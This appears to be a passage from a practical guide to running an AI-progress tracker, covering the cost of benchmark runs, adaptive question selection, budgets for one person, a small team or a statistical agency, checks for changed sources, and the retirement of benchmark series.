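The cost of testing a model depends mainly on how long it works on each task and how much its developer charges. The table draws on *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests construction accounting; Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026); Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*; and *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests how well models translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean.

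| Suite | What one run covers | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | 40 tasks, five attempts each | $35–57 for two Claude models, before any reasoning |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Eight benchmarks | About $800 (median) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine benchmarks | $2,700 for GPT-6 Astra's output alone, at its highest setting |
| AutoformBench | 341 tasks | About $14,000 (average of nine models) |

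The figure for GPT-6 Astra is calculated from list prices. The model produced 54.3 million tokens, which cost $2,715 at $50 per million. Input tokens cost extra, so the budgets below assume $4,400 for a full run.

A lower reasoning setting is much cheaper. At "high" instead of "max", GPT-6 Astra produced less than half as many tokens and scored 55 instead of 57. A small team could reasonably choose the cheaper setting, but it has to do so before the series begins, because switching later would look like a decline in the model's ability.

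Some combinations of model and benchmark cost far more to test than the average. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a total cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Testing Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark would have cost about another $20,000, so the researchers skipped that test. A tracker that leaves out expensive models may miss the ones that set records.

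Subscriptions can be cheaper than paying by the token. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasting agents, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through plans costing about $220 a month each and estimated that metered access might cost ten times as much. To compare costs between years, a tracker can apply one frozen price list to every model's token use, as *AstaBench* (2025) does, so that a price cut isn't mistaken for a gain in efficiency.

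Human comparison scores can cost more than running the models. If skilled professionals charge $100 an hour, having three people attempt each of 50 four-hour tasks would cost $60,000. Three attempts at a single 40-hour task would cost $12,000, which helps to explain why evaluators often estimate rather than measure the human time for their longest tasks.

### Cheaper testing by choosing questions

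A model's answers to a few well-chosen questions can predict many of its other scores. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used these answers to estimate each question's difficulty and which abilities it drew on, then tested new models in three repeated steps:

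1. The computer chooses the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. This is usually one the model has a middling chance of getting right.
2. The model answers, and the computer updates its estimate of the model's abilities.
3. The computer uses the new estimate to choose the next question.

After 16 questions, the method predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. When it also took each question's expected length into account, it reached that accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing only the questions expected to use the fewest tokens worked much worse, because many of them are poor measures of ability.

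"Unseen" here means that the new model had not been tested on those tasks. The predictions depend on other models' results on the same tasks, so the method cannot predict scores on a benchmark that has not yet been run on any model.

An error of seven points is acceptable for a rough profile of a model but large for tracking progress. In the middle of ARC-AGI's range, seven points correspond to about 1.4 points on the ECI, or five weeks of progress at the recent pace. On WeirdML, seven points correspond to about three months of progress.

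The larger risk is a new kind of model. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, their strengths did not follow the pattern of earlier models, so a tracker using this method might have made badly wrong predictions for everything else from a few answers. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main data. They found no significant loss of accuracy in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that was one model on 16 tasks, and most of their questions were short with clear right answers.

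Ndzomga found direct evidence of this problem in tests of AI agents. Smaller sets of tasks predicted scores well for familiar agents, with an R² of 0.90, but this fell to 0.65 for agents built on unfamiliar software. They predicted rankings much more reliably, with a correlation of 0.92 even for unfamiliar software. That is enough for someone choosing which agent to buy, but a tracker has to measure the gap between models' scores, because a new record-holder ranks first by definition.

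Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%. Dropping the hardest tasks also saves money because they are expensive to run. On AutoformBench, the 125 tasks that at most one model solved accounted for 52% of the cost. But a test without the hardest tasks will saturate sooner because it leaves less room for future models to improve.

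*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money in a different way, by predicting during an attempt whether the agent will succeed and then stopping the attempt early. It largely preserved scores and rankings on three benchmarks, even for agents the predictor wasn't trained on. It could still underrate a new model that is unusually good at recovering from a bad start.

A sensible compromise is to use short tests for minor releases and run the full benchmark when a model might set a record or a developer announces a new training method. Each short test should also include about 100 randomly chosen questions. Their average has a standard error of up to five points, which is small enough to detect prediction errors of ten points or more. Ndzomga also recommends a full run after a large jump in capability.

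### Three versions by budget

The next table prices three versions of the tracker. It budgets about $240,000 per full-time employee, which includes costs other than pay. This is the average implied by Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), which reports spending of $5 million with 21 full-time employees.

| | One person | Small team | Statistical agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The eleven public series | The same, plus its own tests and one company's records | Its own survey and the small team's work, under contract |
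| Staff | 140 hours at $50 (both assumed): $7,000 | Three people: $720,000 | Included below |
| Model tests | Ten models on a 40-task suite: about $500 | Twelve models on a broad suite (assumed $4,400 each) and four on a harder one: $109,000 | Included below |
| Human comparison scores | None | $60,000 (assumed) | Included below |
| Data partner or survey | Free | $50,000 (assumed) | Survey, at the cost of BTOS: $2.23 million; contract: $940,000 |
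| Yearly total | About $7,500 | About $940,000 | About $3.2 million, plus $5.5 million of respondents' time |

The 140 hours cover four hours for each monthly update, 12 for each quarterly one and 44 for a yearly review. One person can notice changes and describe them fairly, but if a published score jumps, they usually can't rerun the test to find out why. They can copy the ECI, along with its date, instead of building their own capability index. The blogger datamager has shown that one person can build an index from public scores, but keeping it sound takes much more work than copying the ECI.

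Staff account for about three-quarters of the small team's budget, so cheaper testing would not reduce the total much. The team's main advantage is control, since it can keep the test setup fixed, run old models on a new benchmark and ask its data partner for figures from the same group of customers over time.

Of the three, only a statistical agency can establish national levels, but it is slow to change its questions. The Census Bureau has to invite 30 days of public comment before making a substantive change to BTOS. In spring 2025 its permission to test new AI questions was on hold, so it requested approval for the questions before testing them. An agency that already runs a suitable survey would pay far less than the table suggests, because adding two questions costs only a small fraction of what the whole survey costs.

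Most organisations should start with the one-person version and run it for a year. By then they will know which uncertain readings delayed a decision, and can spend money on improving those.

### The release calendar and checks for changed sources

Each series needs an entry in a shared calendar with the expected release date, the period the data will cover, who will copy the data and when to treat the release as late. For series without a timetable, such as METR's, someone should check for new data on the last day of each quarter.

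The calendar should also include foreseeable breaks, such as the launch of ARC-AGI-4 and the month when the Canaries Dashboard's window moves past November 2022.

Some breaks are easy to miss because only a label changes. The Census Bureau used to label each Annual Business Survey with the year it collected the data. The edition that began in May 2026 is called "Reference Year 2025", after the year it describes, so two different editions can both appear to be the 2025 survey. The survey has also absorbed a separate survey on research and development, with some questions rewritten.

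Artificial Analysis announces changes to its tests and grading, but a script that copies only the scores would not record them. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63. It later replaced several tests with harder ones and gave the same model 51. Someone who treated the two scores as one series would wrongly conclude that the model had got much worse. The August update had also replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests, which helped raise one model's score by 2.7 points.

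Four checks catch most changes of this kind:

1. **Save the method page with the data.** Software can compare it with the previous copy and highlight any differences. Newsletters such as Doroshenko's, which lists changes on many benchmark leaderboards, provide a free second alert.
2. **Download old values again.** If scores have moved for models that nobody retested, the method has probably changed.
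3. **Record the version and status of each score.** The AI researcher Raschka notes the index version and snapshot date in a public gallery of models. The gallery also uses estimates while tests are pending, and a tracker should label these so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.
4. **Recalculate one published figure each quarter.** Artificial Analysis (2026) said in June that its cost per task was the total cost divided by the number of tasks. A later page from Artificial Analysis describes a weighted average, so multiplying it by the number of tasks no longer gives the total.

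People should also grade a sample of answers by hand. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The team then declared the benchmark solved. Anyone relying on the automatic score would have thought agents still had plenty of room to improve.

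### Retiring and replacing a series

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it, so replacing benchmarks has to be routine. Without an overlap between the old and new benchmarks, a tracker loses its history. Globaia's dashboard used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until November 2026, when version 5 re-scored only the newest models. The dashboard could no longer show progress since 2023, so Globaia switched to the ECI.

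Running four older models on a new version would cost about $18,000, at an assumed $4,400 per run. That is a small part of the team's budget, but the team has to run the models while the developers still offer them.

The following rules are judgements, and the tracker's owner should adopt them before any particular series is in trouble.

| | Benchmark | Survey or company data |
|---|---|---|
| Start looking for a replacement | Six months before the best score is likely to reach 80% | When the publisher announces a change or misses two releases |
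| Minimum overlap | Four models that score between 10% and 90% on both tests | One full survey cycle, or three months of payments |
| Retire the old series | When the overlap is complete and the leading models score too close together to rank | When the overlap is complete, or the publisher stops |
| Afterwards | Keep running it on record-setting models for a year if this is cheap | Keep the final dated copy and explain why it ended |

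Artificial Analysis did something similar in June 2026, when it dropped the saturated benchmark IFBench from its index but kept publishing new models' results on it. Those results are useful if a later model does unexpectedly badly on an old skill.

An overlap isn't always possible. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended its Business Response Survey, so official figures on remote work at businesses stopped in 2022. The Census Bureau didn't add questions on the subject to BTOS until late 2024. When there is a gap like this, the tracker should show two separate lines.

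Nobody should retire a series within three months after it raises an alarm, unless its publisher has stopped publishing it, because people are quick to find faults in a measure when its results are unwelcome.

### Funders, partners and staff

A series can end even when it is popular and works well. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has stopped adding new models because its team is now studying how reliable agents are. It stopped despite having funders such as Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and free access from OpenAI and Google to test their models. A tracker that relied on it for current scores would have needed a replacement at short notice.

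The sample tracker has similar weak points. METR supplies two of the four annual baselines and needs AI companies' cooperation for some of its work. Epoch AI relies on donors and paying clients. Google DeepMind commissioned the paper behind the ECI, and OpenAI commissioned the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI publishes its funders and conflicts of interest, so readers can judge them. But a tracker should include some measures that AI companies did not pay for.

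Once a year, the owner should list the funders and data suppliers behind every row and work out which rows would disappear if any one of them left. A reserve of six months' running costs is also sensible. Twice a year, a second person should produce the monthly update from the written instructions alone, so that the tracker doesn't depend on one employee.

### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign |
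|---|---|
| A source changes its method | Scores move for models that nobody has retested |
| A benchmark saturates | The best models bunch together near the top, while a harder test still separates them |
| An automatic grader makes mistakes | People who mark a sample of answers disagree with it |
| A payment company's mix of customers shifts | The overall adoption rate moves, but the rates for small, medium and large firms do not |
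| A survey loses respondents | The number of replies falls, or more of them are "do not know" |
| Old data appear as new | The latest value covers the same period as the previous one |
| A shortened test misleads | Its predictions for the random questions are all too low or all too high |
| The warning rule fires too often | Analysts close alarms without writing down a reason |
| The work depends on one person | Updates stop when that person is on holiday |
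| Nobody uses the tracker | Its owner can't name a decision that it informed in the past year |
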